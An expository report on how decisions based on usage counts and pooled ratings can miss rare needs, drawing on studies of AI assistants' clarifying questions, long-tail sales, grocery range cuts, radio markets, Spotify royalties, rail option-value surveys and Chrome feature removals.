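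The method depends on engineers choosing the right groups in advance. It also needs enough raters from each group. If a group makes up 1% of users, estimating its preferences as precisely as those of the whole population requires about 100 times as many comparisons in total. Brodkey and colleagues also proved that the worst-case guarantee doesn't improve if the available user information is unrelated to what users want. For example, age and gender may reveal little about who has just lost access to an account.

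An assistant can also ask students about their family income. If answering the question reduced every student's benefit by 0.1 units, the average benefit would still be 5.8. But most students would get 0.9 units instead of 1, so they would prefer an assistant that gave them A straight away. Pooled ratings can therefore discourage questions that would solve the problem.

Older assistants rarely asked users to clarify ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Most models recognised a majority of the ambiguous questions when told to look for ambiguity. When only told to answer, even the models that asked most often requested clarification on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie suggest that this is because training rewards direct answers,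 but they didn't test this explanation.

Some newer models asked for missing information much more often. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 500 simulated requests that lacked crucial information and scored how well they asked for it. The average score was 24.2%, and 12 older models scored below 10%. The newest models tested, including GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%. Companies have since released several generations of models, so these scores may not describe current assistants.

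Asking users for more information every time would be tiresome, so under OpenAI's published rules, as quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), the assistant should usually attempt an answer and mention what further information would help, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious. An admissions assistant could follow this rule by giving its usual advice and adding that students from low-income families should ask about grants.

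Many assistants also store facts about a user between conversations, but this doesn't guarantee that they will mention relevant facts they still lack. Litvak and Liu (2026), in *The Severance Problem*, tested five models on 30 requests for advice, using ten invented people. Giving the models facts about the person made their advice better suited to that person and reduced harmful advice. But all five models then mentioned fewer of the relevant facts that were still missing, and they made up information in 3.7% to 11.7% of answers, compared with at most 1% when they had no facts about the person.

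Litvak and Liu then gave the models a checklist of things they might not know, such as the person's health, finances and family duties. When the models had no stored facts, the checklist at least doubled the number of relevant gaps each one mentioned and reduced harmful advice in all five. When they had stored facts, it also reduced both harmful advice and made-up information, though another AI model rated the answers slightly less useful. An assistant can therefore get better at spotting unusual needs without new training, at least when its instructions list the kinds of need to look for.

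## Sales and listening data from markets with many rarely chosen products

Records of millions of purchases, rentals and listens suggest that rarely chosen products can be worth a great deal in total, and that nearly everyone wants one now and then. Shops can often drop some slow sellers without losing sales, but a grocer that dropped more than half its range lost a lot of business.

### What obscure books are worth to buyers

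Every physical shop needs its products to sell often enough to cover the rent on their shelf space. According to Anderson's 2004 magazine article *The Long Tail*, which made the phrase famous, an average record shop had to sell at least two copies of a CD a year to pay for its half inch of shelf, and an average cinema would show a film only if it could attract 1,500 people over two weeks. Online shops can list another title at very little cost, so they can sell the long tail, the many products that are each rarely chosen but together make up a notable share of total sales.

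Brynjolfsson, Smith and Hu (2003), in *Consumer Surplus in the Digital Economy*, estimated how much this extra choice was worth to people who bought books online. Amazon listed 23 times as many titles as a typical Barnes & Noble superstore. It published sales ranks but not sales, so the researchers used a publisher's figures to estimate how many copies a book at each rank sold. By their estimate, Americans spent roughly $578 million online in 2000 on titles outside the top 100,000, which few shops would have stocked. They converted this spending into a gain for buyers:

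gain to buyers = spending on obscure titles / (e − 1)

Here e is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If buyers hardly react to a price rise, many of them must have been willing to pay well above the old price, so a low e means a large gain. The team inferred e from publishers' profit margins, because a publisher can charge a high markup only if buyers aren't very sensitive to price. An e of 1.56 gives a gain of $1.03 billion, and an e of 1.79 gives $731 million. The working paper estimated that this gain was at least five times what buyers gained from stronger competition and lower prices online, and in a later version Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated seven to ten times.

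These figures depend heavily on demand at prices that nobody has observed. The formula assumes e stays the same at any price, so a few buyers would still pay ten or a hundred times the normal price. Demand at more than ten times the normal price accounts for 16% to 28% of the estimated gain. A rare need with a very high value per use would fall in this part of the curve, but the study assumes such buyers exist and doesn't identify any.

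The estimate also treats a book that sells poorly across the country as unavailable in shops. Quan and Williams (2018), in *Product variety, across‐market demand heterogeneity, and the value of online retail*, showed that this can exaggerate the gain from online variety, because local shops stock what local people want. Suppose a snow boot ranks 50,000th nationally but sells well in one mountain town. If researchers assume that every shop stocks only the national bestsellers, they will count each online sale of the boot in that town as a need that no shop could have met, even though a local shop stocks it. Using detailed data from an online retailer, Quan and Williams found that demand for the same product varied substantially between places, and that the gains from online variety were smaller once they allowed for this.

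### Hits and niches

The total gain can be large even when most sales go to hits. Elberse (2008) argued in *Should You Invest in the Long Tail?* that companies should be wary of investing heavily in niche products. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Long Tail Tale* reported that she examined more than 32 million plays over three months on Rhapsody, an online music service. The top 10% of tracks accounted for 78% of plays, and at Quickflix, a film rental company, the top 10% of titles accounted for 48% of rentals, according to Nicholson in *For Online Consumption, the Web Is All About Cool*. The other 90% of Rhapsody's tracks together had about seven million plays.

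Anderson replied, according to Techdirt's *Selling To The Long Tail Doesn't Mean You Ignore The Hits*, that the result depends on where one draws the line between hits and the tail. The top 10% of a large catalogue can be a very long list. *Anatomy of the Long Tail* (Goel, Broder and colleagues, 2010) analysed data from Yahoo's music service that included 702,896 songs. The top 10% would be about 70,000 songs, more than the 50,000 that a large physical shop carried. Defining hits as a fixed number of titles, such as the top 1,000, has the opposite problem, because those titles become a smaller part of the catalogue as it grows. *Is Tom Cruise Threatened?*, by Tan and Netessine, adjusted for growth in the number of films on offer and also found demand shifting towards hits.

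Elberse's more serious challenge is that people value obscure titles less. Film renters rated them lower than popular ones, and The Wilson Quarterly quoted her as calling it a myth "that obscure books, films, and songs are treasured". Goel and colleagues found the same pattern for films on Netflix, but on Yahoo's music service the most obscure songs had slightly higher average ratings than the most popular ones. A title with a low average rating can also have a few very satisfied users. Among Netflix users, 85% had given at least four stars out of five to a film that a large rental shop probably wouldn't have stocked.

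### Nearly everyone wants something obscure

Goel's team studied whether demand for obscure items comes from a small group of enthusiasts or from most people wanting one occasionally. They used nearly 100 million Netflix film ratings, 755 million Yahoo music ratings, 2.6 billion web searches, 2.5 billion clicks on search results, and a month of complete browsing records from about 100,000 Americans.

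For a shop that stocks only the most popular items, they counted a person as 100% satisfied if it had everything that person had rated, and 90% satisfied if it had at least nine-tenths of it. They set the size of the stock to match a large physical shop:

| | 3,000 most popular films | 50,000 most popular songs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all ratings covered | 87% | 66% |
| Users 100% satisfied | 11% | 5% |
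| Users 90% satisfied | 63% | 32% |
| Users 90% satisfied if everyone chose at random in proportion to popularity | 14% | almost none |

The film shop would cover 87% of demand, but 89% of its customers would at least once want a film it didn't stock. Cutting the tail would therefore inconvenience most people occasionally, as well as a few people often. The last row shows that some people stick mostly to hits, while others look for obscure titles much more than average. If everyone had the same mild interest in obscure films, far fewer people would find nearly everything they wanted among the 3,000.

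Small additions to the stock can satisfy many more people. Expanding a catalog from 3,000 to 3,500 films covers only another 2% of ratings, but it raises the share of users who are 90% satisfied from 63% to 70%. In web search, covering 96% of demand instead of 95% raises the share of such users from 80% to 86%. A company that counts only how often people make a rare type of query would miss how many different people make one.

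Goel and colleagues also showed mathematically how a shop with a slightly larger range could win nearly all of a rival's customers. Suppose shop A stocks 95% of what people look for, and shop B stocks all of that plus another 1%. Customers first try the shop where they last bought something. Each time they look for an item, there is a 1% chance that only B has it. Customers who move to B never have a reason to go back, because B stocks everything A does. After 100 searches each, about 63% of A's customers would have moved. In practice, prices, delivery times and habit would weaken this effect.

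Ratings are an imperfect measure of need, because users rated items mainly to get better recommendations and might not have missed an obscure film that no shop had offered them. Netflix may also have attracted people who were already tired of the selection at their local shop. Similar patterns in web search and browsing make it less likely that this explains the whole result.

### A grocer that cut more than half its range

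Removing products and watching how customers react is a better test of what the products were worth. An online grocer in one American city did this on a large scale in 1997. *The Effect of Product Assortment Changes on Customer Retention* (Borle, Boatwright and colleagues, 2005) compares 840 households that saw a reduced range with 378 that still saw everything. The grocer removed between 24% and 91% of the items in each category, mostly slow sellers. On average, it removed 57% of items, which had brought in about 20% of revenue, according to the study's technical appendix, *Effect of Product Assortment Changes on Customer Retention*.

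Over the next six months, the cuts lengthened the average time between orders by 25.0% and reduced the amount spent per order by 4.8%. Together, these changes imply that total spending fell by just under a quarter, slightly more than the removed items had been bringing in. Customers apparently bought few substitutes from the grocer, or took some of their other shopping elsewhere too. Most of the loss came from people ordering less often, which a manager who looked only at the size of each order would have missed.

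Earlier studies had found little or no harm from cutting items. In an experiment, Xavier Drèze and colleagues (1994) removed the least popular 10% of items in eight categories and gave bestsellers more shelf space, and sales rose by nearly 4%. Peter Boatwright and Joseph Nunes (2001, corrected in 2004) studied 42 categories at the same online grocer and found no significant change in sales. One shop described in the trade press cut its cat litter range from 26 items to 16 and made 87% more profit on it.

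The choice of categories explains much of the disagreement. When Borle and colleagues applied their model to the categories in the Drèze study, spending per order rose by 13.3% and the time between orders rose by 14.2%, so total sales hardly changed. Boatwright and Nunes had mostly studied products that people buy often, such as milk and bread. Sales fell more in categories that people bought from less often, with each extra day between purchases associated with a further loss of 2.23% of the category's sales. Sales in a category that people buy from every 30 days would be expected to fall by about 22 percentage points more than in one they buy from every 20 days.

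Borle's team suggested that shoppers may come to rarely bought categories with a specific need that no other item meets, or may want more choice because they know the products less well. The team couldn't distinguish between these explanations with its data. The size of the cuts may also have played a part, because the grocer made deeper cuts in many of these categories. It removed 31% of milk and cream items, which had made up 2.3% of that category's revenue. It removed 84% of salt, spices and seasoning items, and although hardly anyone bought each one, together they had made up 62.3% of their category's revenue.

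In 55 of the 76 categories analyzed, including cookies and peanut butter, removing items that a household had bought before had no clear effect on how often it bought from that category. In 23 categories, removing items the household had never bought raised the category's share of the household's spending, perhaps because a shorter list was easier to browse.

After households lost their usual items, the estimated drop in purchases was largest for baby food and pet food, followed by nappies. Substitutes for these products may be hard to find, since a baby or a cat may refuse another brand or be unable to tolerate it. Customers weren't asked for their reasons, but the pattern fits the idea that losing a product matters most when it has no acceptable substitute.

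### Radio stations and the neighbours who share a taste

A grocer can see its customers leave, but there is no similar record of people who never had a product they liked. Local radio is a good place to study these people because a station's costs are fixed, and in the 1990s people could hear only stations within range. In *Preference Externalities*, Waldfogel (1999) used 1997 data from 246 American radio markets to test whether people get more choice when more of their neighbours share their tastes.

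Radio formats with a mostly Black audience attracted 61% of Black Americans' listening but only about 3% of white Americans' listening. Each additional 100,000 Black residents in a city was associated with about 0.7 more stations with these formats, while additional white residents were associated with slightly fewer. Listeners who preferred these formats therefore had fewer stations to choose from in cities with few Black residents than in cities with many.

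Black listeners' preference for stations aimed at them hardly showed in total listening. In markets with no such station, 17.3% of Black residents had the radio on in an average quarter of an hour, compared with 18.3% in markets with four or more. But in the markets with four or more, only about a third of Black listeners chose a station aimed at white audiences. A usage count includes people who settle for a second-best option in the same total as people who get what they want. The data compare markets at one point in time, so other differences between the markets may explain part of the pattern. They also don't show how much better the preferred stations were for listeners.

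Waldfogel also described how a growing market can take away a person's favourite product. If a new station attracts some of an existing station's listeners, the existing station may no longer cover its costs, and the people who still preferred it lose it. In his 1999 paper, Waldfogel found signs that groups reduced each other's choice in this way. He was more cautious in the published version (Waldfogel, 2003), where he described the effects between groups as much smaller than those within them, and not consistently in one direction.

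In *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*, Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2016) estimated how far the mix of radio stations favoured the majority. They calculated that, for the actual mix to be the best one, a planner would have to give white listeners two to three times as much weight as Black listeners, and non-Hispanic listeners 1.5 to two times as much as Hispanic listeners. These weights depend on the model's estimates of what stations cost to run. In an earlier version of the paper, they attributed the difference between the two results partly to Hispanic listeners making more use of stations aimed at other people than Black listeners did.

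*Race and radio* (Siegelman and Waldfogel, 2001) found that policies to promote minority ownership of stations increased programming for minorities. The internet also helps small audiences by combining them across many cities into one large enough to cover a fixed cost. Some needs are so rare that even the combined audience is too small. Waldfogel gives the example of diseases that affect too few people for a treatment to be profitable.

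### Spotify's threshold of 1,000 streams

Spotify keeps little-played tracks available, which costs it very little, but it doesn't pay royalties on all of them. Since April 2024, a track has needed at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months to earn recording royalties, according to Spotify's *Track monetization eligibility*. It also needs a minimum number of different listeners. Spotify doesn't disclose that number because doing so would make cheating easier.

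Spotify checks every month whether a track qualifies for royalties and doesn't pay for streams from earlier months, as Label Worx's *How Spotify Royalty Calculations Work Regarding Minimum Stream Eligibility* explains. Suppose one song has 80 streams every month and another has 90. The first reaches 960 a year and never earns anything. The second passes the 1,000-stream threshold in its twelfth month and earns royalties from then on, but nothing for its first 990 streams.

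The rule excludes most tracks but very little listening. The data company Luminate found that 88% of available tracks had fewer than 1,000 streams in 2025, as Nialler9's *Why 88% of Spotify songs didn’t make any revenue last year* reported. That figure covers the wider market, so applying it to Spotify is an inference. By Spotify's count, tracks above the threshold account for 99.5% of all streams.

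Spotify's *Why don’t songs with fewer than 1,000 annual streams earn recording royalties* (2024) says that the excluded tracks had earned an average of $0.02 a month each, and that Spotify keeps none of this money, which goes to tracks above the threshold. According to ABC News' *You use Spotify to listen to music*, musicians also have to reach a minimum balance before they can withdraw money from a distributor. A few cents may therefore never reach them. Spotify introduced the threshold alongside other changes that dealt with fraud and non-music tracks, according to CREATe's *Rethinking Royalties* (2023).

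Critics object that the rule moves money from the least-played musicians to the most-played. Castle (2025) argued in *Spotify’s Royalty Threshold Is Conscious Parallelism Reshaping the Music Business* that it disproportionately harms independent musicians and smaller rights holders. Tony van Veen, chief executive of Disc Makers, which serves independent musicians, estimated that these musicians lost $46.9 million in 2024, according to RouteNote's *How has Spotify’s 1,000-stream threshold affected indie artists?* For scale, Spotify paid out $11 billion for 2025, according to Digimuziek's *20 jaar Spotify* (2026).

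Spotify and its critics roughly agree on the average loss per track. Hypebot's *Spotify Responds* gives a critic's count of 175.5 million tracks below the threshold. Dividing van Veen's estimate by this count gives about 27 cents per track per year, and Spotify's average of $0.02 a month comes to 24 cents a year. A musician with many tracks can lose much more. If a stream pays a third of a cent, the rule costs a musician with 100 recordings $300 a year when each recording has 900 streams, while a musician with the same 90,000 streams on one song loses nothing.

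For listeners, the rule is a weak example of harm to rare needs, because they can still play the tracks. Losing 27 cents a year is also unlikely to stop anyone from recording music, although no study has tested this. But the threshold treats a recording that a few hundred people love the same as one that somebody uploaded only to collect royalties. Spotify also has rules that depend on what a track is. In October 2026, Spotify said it had excluded more than 50 million tracks from its recommendations that year because it classified them as spam or "slop" (EconoTimes, *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations*, 2026). This approach can spare a little-played song that people value, if the classification is accurate.

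### Needs that sales records miss

Sales records show what people chose from the products and prices on offer, but not whether they chose out of need or taste. A $30 purchase of a book about a child's rare illness leaves the same record for the parent who buys it as a $30 out-of-print thriller does for its buyer. The grocery experiment is more informative than any sales total because the two buyers might react very differently if their book disappeared. Even in that experiment, the data don't distinguish a parent who easily found the same baby formula at another shop from one who searched for weeks.

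Records also leave out people who never found the product or couldn't afford it. Borle and colleagues followed existing customers, so their results don't include anyone who would have become a customer if the grocer had kept an item it removed. Goel's team left out songs with fewer than 20 ratings, which excluded some of the rarest tastes. A product that a shop has never stocked has zero sales there, whether nobody wants it or a thousand people need it. To tell these cases apart, someone has to ask people who aren't in the records.

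## Surveys of what people would pay to keep a service

Economists can measure what a service is worth through surveys instead of counting how often people use it. Some ask users how much they would accept to give the service up. Others ask residents, including people who never use it, how much they would pay to keep it available. The answers show that how much people value a service can differ greatly from how often they use it. But the amounts are rough estimates, and the surveys reach few of the people who depend most on a rarely used service.

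### Paying people to give something up

Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, offered American Facebook users between $1 and $1,000 to stay off Facebook for a month. Each person could accept or refuse a single offer. Because the offers varied, the researchers could estimate the median value, the amount at which half of users would accept. They told participants that the choices of one person in 200 would be carried out, and they paid only after checking that the person had stayed off Facebook. The median was $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017, a difference that could be due to chance.

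The team also asked American internet users whether they would give up whole categories of service for a year in exchange for money, and collected nearly 65,000 answers. The choices were hypothetical. In 2017 the median value of a year's access was $17,530 for search engines, $1,173 for video and $168 for music.

A small British survey from 2018 allows a comparison of value with use for the other five categories. Coyle and Nguyen (2023) reported that respondents used email, social media and messaging most intensively, and that online shopping and maps were among the least used.

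| Category | Median value per year (US, 2017) | Intensity of use (UK, 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Email | $8,414 | High |
| Maps | $3,648 | Low |
| Online shopping | $842 | Low |
| Social media | $322 | High |
| Instant messaging | $155 | High |

People use email heavily and value it highly, but they value maps 11 times as much as social media despite using maps much less. The average user spent 50 minutes a day on Facebook and Instagram, or about 300 hours a year, so social media are worth roughly $1 an hour. Maps would be worth $12 an hour even if people used them for 50 minutes a day.

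None of these services meets a rare need, though, and a median wouldn't show the value of one that did. If a service is worth $10,000 a year to 1% of people and nothing to anyone else, its median value is zero and its average value is $100. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that medians work only for services that at least half of the sample uses. An average includes the 1% but is easily distorted. In a sample of 500, only five people would belong to the 1%, and five careless answers could double the average.

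The results also depend on who answers. In a laboratory experiment, European students required a median of €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month, because they relied on it to coordinate with family and friends. When the same team had American internet users rank the loss of 25 goods and services, WhatsApp mattered least. In that ranking, losing public transport for a year also mattered less than a $5 drop in earnings. That may be true of a typical American who drives everywhere, but the ranking doesn't show how much the loss would matter to people who can't get to work without a bus.

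### What AI assistants are worth to their users

*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of yes-or-no question to value a month's access to all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In March 2026, 1,908 American users received hypothetical offers of up to $500. The median value rose from about $3 a month in July 2025 to about $11, and the average rose from $98 to $124.50.

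The average is much higher than the median because some users value the tools far more than most do. About 12% of respondents refused even $500. If each were counted at $500, they would contribute $60 to the average, nearly half of it. The team estimated the total value to American users at $172 billion a year. In July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* raised the estimate to $183 billion because the number of users had grown, although the average value per user had fallen slightly.

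Frequency of use was the strongest predictor of how much someone valued AI tools. The median value was about $37 a month higher among regular users than among infrequent users. People who spent more time on Facebook also valued it more. Usage signals can therefore help identify which users value a service most, even if they are a poor guide to whether one service, such as maps, is worth more than another, such as social media. But the AI survey measured the value of all uses together, so it can't show whether someone who rarely opens an assistant would be much worse off without it on those few occasions.

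### Paying for something one may never use

In 1964 the economist Burton Weisbrod argued that a park or hospital can be worth keeping even if its users' fees never cover its costs. People who might need it someday benefit from having it available, but they pay no fee unless they use it. Suppose a small hospital costs $500,000 a year to run and collects $400,000 in fees, which is the most its patients would pay. If 10,000 other households would each pay $15 a year to keep it open, it is worth $550,000 a year in total. An owner who looked only at fees would close it. The same argument applies to little-used phone boxes and ticket offices.

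Part of what those households would pay may reflect the treatment they expect to need, and only the rest is option value. For example, a driver may think there is a one-in-ten chance each year that her car will break down and a train will save her €100. Her expected gain is €10 a year. If she would pay €14 a year to keep the line open, her option value is €4, which is like the extra people pay for insurance beyond the payouts they expect.

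In *Public transport option values. Review and case study for the Netherlands*, Geurs (2007) measured option value on two regional rail lines that covered less than half of their costs. Residents chose between packages that combined different train frequencies, station closures and changes in local property tax. From 779 usable questionnaires, he estimated that train users would pay about €8 a month on top of what they expected to gain from their journeys. Drivers who hadn't taken the train in the past year, but saw it as a possible backup, would pay €12 a month.

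The €12 probably includes the value of some expected use. Geurs set these drivers' expected gain at zero because they currently made no train journeys, but a backup is worth having only if they might travel on it. If they expected to gain €3 a month from occasional emergency trips, their option value would be €9. Adding the full €12 to a forecast that already included those trips would count €3 twice.

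### Two rural railway lines in northern England

Johnson, Jackson and Nash (2013), in *The Wider Value of Rural Rail Provision*, posted 2,000 questionnaires to residents near the Settle–Carlisle and Leeds–Lancaster lines. They received 223 that they could analyse. Respondents chose between a train and a replacement coach, with different intervals between services, post office opening hours and changes in local tax. They also rated how much various reasons mattered to them, and the researchers divided each group's total in proportion to these ratings. In places with a station, the yearly value of having a train instead of a coach was:

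| Reason | Train users | People who rarely or never used the train |
|---|---|---|
| Current use | £9.30 | £3.90 |
| Possible future use (option value) | £21.90 | £11.80 |
| Benefit to other people | £34.70 | £19.00 |
| Less congestion and pollution | £22.40 | £11.80 |
| **Total** | **£88.30** | **£46.40** |

Planners already count current use, congestion and pollution separately, so they should add only the option value and the benefit to other people. For train users, these two come to £56.60, about two-thirds of the total. This split is rough, because a reason that someone rates twice as highly isn't necessarily worth twice as much money to them.

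The people who rarely or never used the train were still willing to pay about half as much as its users, although their journeys hardly appear in passenger counts. But a little-used service doesn't always have a high option value. Johnson and colleagues found lower option values than an earlier study of a commuter line between North Berwick and Edinburgh, which estimated £207 a year for users and £249 for non-users. They suggest that residents of remote areas see less chance of needing their infrequent trains. Non-users who lived up to 5 km from the rural lines, in places without a station, had no measurable preference for the train.

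Option value can affect a decision even when it is small in absolute terms. In *Option and non-use values and rail project appraisal*, Laird, Geurs and Nash examined five British rail projects and found that option and non-use values matter a lot where the benefits to passengers are low.

### A station closure in figures

The British government's guidance for transport planners, *TAG Unit A4.1 Social Impact Appraisal* (2022), sets out how to include option value when a local service opens or closes. Planners can assign a yearly sum to each household near the service. This sum also covers the value people place on the service for other people's sake. In the guidance's own illustration, a good train service is worth £200 a year to each household and the frequent bus that replaces it is worth £110. If 800 households live close enough to the station to be affected, then:

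loss per household = £200 − £110 = £90 a year

total loss = 800 × £90 = £72,000 a year

Part of the £72,000 may duplicate benefits counted elsewhere, so planners should repeat the calculation at 60% of the full values, which gives £43,200. If closing the station would save £60,000 a year after planners have counted the losses to passengers and all other effects, the station is worth keeping only at the full value. If no bus replaced the train, the loss would be £160,000, or £96,000 at the reduced value, and the station would be worth keeping at either value.

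However, planners leave these sums out of the main estimate and use them only in a second calculation, to check whether the ranking of the options changes. The main estimate in this example would therefore favour closure. Transport Scotland's *Closures guidance* allows a rail closure only if keeping the service would not be good value for money compared with closing it.

In most cases, the British guidance recommends a scale instead of a monetary value. Losing a service has a "large" impact if it affects more than 1,000 households, a "moderate" one for 250 to 999, and a "slight" one for fewer. The scale counts every household that could use the service, whether or not it does, so it is fairer to rare needs than a passenger count. But it ignores how much each household loses. A village of 200 households that loses its only public transport scores "slight", even if some residents can no longer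 reach a hospital.

The guidance also assigns no monetary option value to services that people can't use to commute. A midday bus that takes people shopping or to medical appointments may be valuable as a backup, but there is no evidence on how valuable, so planners describe its benefits in words. The least frequent services are therefore the most likely to be left out of the calculation.

### Inflated answers

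Critics doubt the largest sums stated in surveys. Marginal Revolution's *The value of Facebook and other digital services* (2018), a post on an economics blog, called the figure of more than $17,000 a year for search engines hard to believe. The ranking exercise supports this doubt, because people ranked losing all search engines for a year as worse than earning $500 less but not as bad as earning $1,000 less. Brynjolfsson's team explains that the ranking is closer to a measure of what people would pay for something, which is usually less than what they would accept to give it up. The two methods put services in a similar order, so the order is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

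Valuations based on real payments aren't consistently lower than hypothetical ones. In the student experiment, phone maps were worth €59 a month, or about €700 a year, far below the hypothetical $3,648. But Facebook users' median was $38 a month, or about $450 a year, more than the hypothetical $322 for all social media together. The samples differed, and multiplying by 12 is only approximate because, as Coyle and Nguyen note, people usually value losing a service for a year at less than 12 times the value of losing it for a month.

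People also have more reason to answer carefully if they think their answers matter. *Truth in Consequentiality* describes a field experiment which suggests that people can answer honestly when they see more than a weak chance of influencing policy. Residents near a threatened railway line may believe they have such influence, but if they don't expect to pay, the belief also tempts them to exaggerate how much the line is worth to them. Johnson's team added post office hours to its questions partly to make this less likely.

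### Income and need

How much people say they would pay depends partly on what they can afford, just as their actual spending does. Johnson and colleagues describe an earlier survey about bus services in a deprived part of Leeds and a richer part of Cheshire. Non-users said they would pay £1.50 a week to keep the buses, while users would pay only £0.50 on top of the value they already got from travelling. One explanation was that the non-users tended to be better off.

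Asking how much people would accept to give up a service removes the limit set by their budget, but someone short of cash may still accept a small payment for giving up something important. In practice, income was only weakly related to the value people placed on AI tools, and not consistently related to the value they placed on Facebook. The British transport guidance partly avoids the problem by using one standard value per household for trains and one for buses, so a poor village counts as much as a rich one of the same size. Planners also assess effects on low-income groups separately.

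### Losing one provider or all of them

The value people place on a whole category of service overstates what they would lose if only one provider closed. The $17,530 for search is the value of having any search engine. If one closed, most people would switch to another and lose much less. People who used Instagram or YouTube valued Facebook less, which suggests these services are partial substitutes. Coyle and Nguyen point out that the value people state for social media as a whole doesn't equal the sum of the values they state for each platform.

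The same applies to AI assistants. The 2026 survey found no significant difference in value between users of different tools, which is consistent with a typical user being able to switch. The $124.50 a month is therefore a poor estimate of the harm from retiring a single model. Researchers can avoid this error by asking about the exact change being considered, as Johnson's team did when it compared the train with a replacement coach. Similarly, under the British guidance, residents served by two stations lose their option value only when both close.

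### People the surveys miss

Even a well-designed question can't measure the needs of people who never answer it. Geurs excluded people over 65 from his analysis because too few took part online, although they are among the most likely to have to stop driving. Fewer than 5% of the respondents in Johnson's survey had no car, so at most 11 people could answer from the experience of depending on public transport. If a need affects 1% of residents, a random sample of 223 would include about two people with that need. To value it, researchers would have to recruit such people directly, for example through patient groups or disability organisations.

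## Records of software features removed by usage count

Browser developers regularly remove features that few websites use, and Google's Chrome team publishes its rules, proposals and many of the results. Some little-used features were removed without any complaints. Another had almost no recorded use, but its removal severely disrupted businesses that depended on it. These records are the nearest thing to a base rate for such removals, although they don't show what share did harm.

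### How Chrome counts use

Chromium is the open-source project behind Chrome, Microsoft Edge and several other browsers. Its developers can add a counter to a feature to record the page views in which a website uses it. Browsers that share statistics send the results to Google, and the developers calculate the percentage of all page views that use the feature. Chromium's *Blink principles of web compatibility* (2017) gives a rule of thumb for interpreting this percentage. The middle column applies it to the document's figure of about 771 billion monthly page views in Chrome, from around 2016.

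| Share of page views | Page views a month | Chromium's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 771 million | Large |
| 0.001% | 7.7 million | Small but not trivial |
| Below 0.00001% | Below 77,000 | Generally trivial |

These thresholds are much lower than the 5% or so at which a product team might start to question a feature. Chromium's developers point out that seriously breaking even 0.0001% of page views would frustrate someone every three seconds.

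They also warn that the share of requests a change breaks can understate the share of page views it ruins. Loading a typical page takes about 100 separate requests for text, images and code. If a change breaks one request in a million, and each broken request makes a page unusable, the change ruins one page view in 10,000.

Sometimes the usage count is far too high to be useful. Some popular code reads every property of an object, whether or not it needs them, so each property appears to be widely used. The developers then search the HTTP Archive, a public collection of data from websites, and read the code of the sites that mention the feature.

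### What happened after removals

Chromium lists the recorded use of several features and what happened when developers removed them:

| Feature | Share of page views | Page views a month | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way of embedding icons in a page (data: URLs in SVG) | Over 0.01% | Over 77 million | Mostly missing icons, with no reports of problems for at least three versions |
| showModalDialog, a dialog box that pauses the page until the user answers | Under 0.006% | Under 46 million | A lot of trouble for users and developers, especially in companies |
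| SVGPathSeg, a tool for editing drawn shapes | About 0.001% | 7.7 million | Many complaints, which eased once a replacement was available |
| Loading parts of a page over FTP, an old file-transfer system | 0.0003% | 2.3 million | No complaints |
| filesystem: URLs in iframes, a way of showing locally stored files inside a page | 0.0000008% | About 6,000 | Severe failures for customers with kiosks |

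Removing the feature with the lowest count caused some of the worst damage. Its use was about a twelfth of the level that Chromium considers trivial, so the developers removed it without a warning period. But customers who ran kiosks (computers set up for a single purpose) depended on it, so the developers had to restore it for the type of app those customers used.

The embedded icons had at least 12,500 times as many page views, yet breaking them mattered little. The developers had also contacted the most important sites before the removal, and at least one site fixed a problem that would probably have been an emergency. If a missing icon costs a visitor a hundredth of a cent, broken kiosk pages do more total harm if they cost more than about $1.25 per view, and a kiosk that stops working could easily cost its owner more than that.

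Counting page views also makes kiosks look less important than they are. Someone who reads the news may load 50 pages in an hour, while a kiosk may load one page in the morning and run it all day. About 200 kiosks each loading one page a day would account for all 6,000 monthly views. Chromium's developers acknowledge that their measure is biased in this way against games and other apps that run on a single page.

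The harm from a removal can also be brief. When Chrome's developers stopped websites from opening pop-up windows as a page closes, a major business application broke. They reversed the change and rushed out a new version, but the customer went eight days without a working application. They then added a setting that lets companies keep the old behaviour, and made the change again.

### What the approval record shows

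Between April 2013 and March 2017, Chromium's developers considered over 200 proposals for changes that would break something on the web, and approved some plan for about 85% of them. Each approval needed the agreement of three senior reviewers, so the process was much more careful than deleting whatever falls below a usage threshold.

The approval rate doesn't measure how often the proposals succeeded, because the approved plan may have differed from the original proposal and the document doesn't record how many approved changes caused serious problems. Some of the proposals also concerned widely used features. For example, the developers blocked a type of web address that made up 0.05% of all navigations because criminals were using it for phishing.

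The examples can't show how often changes caused severe failures, because the developers chose them to illustrate their principles and added some after 2017. The published record is compatible with a rate of 2.4% (four out of 170 changes) or 10% (seventeen). The document is still better evidence than a list of complaints, because it includes removals that led to no reported problems, such as the deletion of some old constants.

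### People the counts leave out

Usage data can misrepresent a whole group of people, however many page views it covers. The Chromium project says its counters record little or no usage from organisations that have turned off the sharing of statistics, from other browsers based on Chromium, or from China, where Google's servers are blocked. Searching public websites through the HTTP Archive doesn't supply the missing data for companies, because the archive rarely includes their internal systems.

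Suppose company computers account for 10% of all page views, but only a tenth of those views reach Google. A feature that appears on 0.05% of company page views and nowhere else has a true share of 0.005%. Its recorded share is about 0.00055%, roughly a ninth of the true figure and below the 0.001% mark. Collecting ten times as much data from the same computers wouldn't correct the error. According to Chromium's developers, this lack of company data made the trouble over showModalDialog worse.

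Starting with version 52 in 2017, Mozilla's standard release of Firefox for Linux played sound only through PulseAudio. Most desktop versions of Linux installed this program by default, but it runs on top of another sound system, ALSA, which can also play sound directly. People who had only ALSA lost sound in their browser. On Mozilla's public bug tracker, developers explained that supporting several sound systems took a lot of work and that their data showed few people without PulseAudio. Users replied that many of those affected had never sent Mozilla any data, because they or their version of Linux had turned data collection off.

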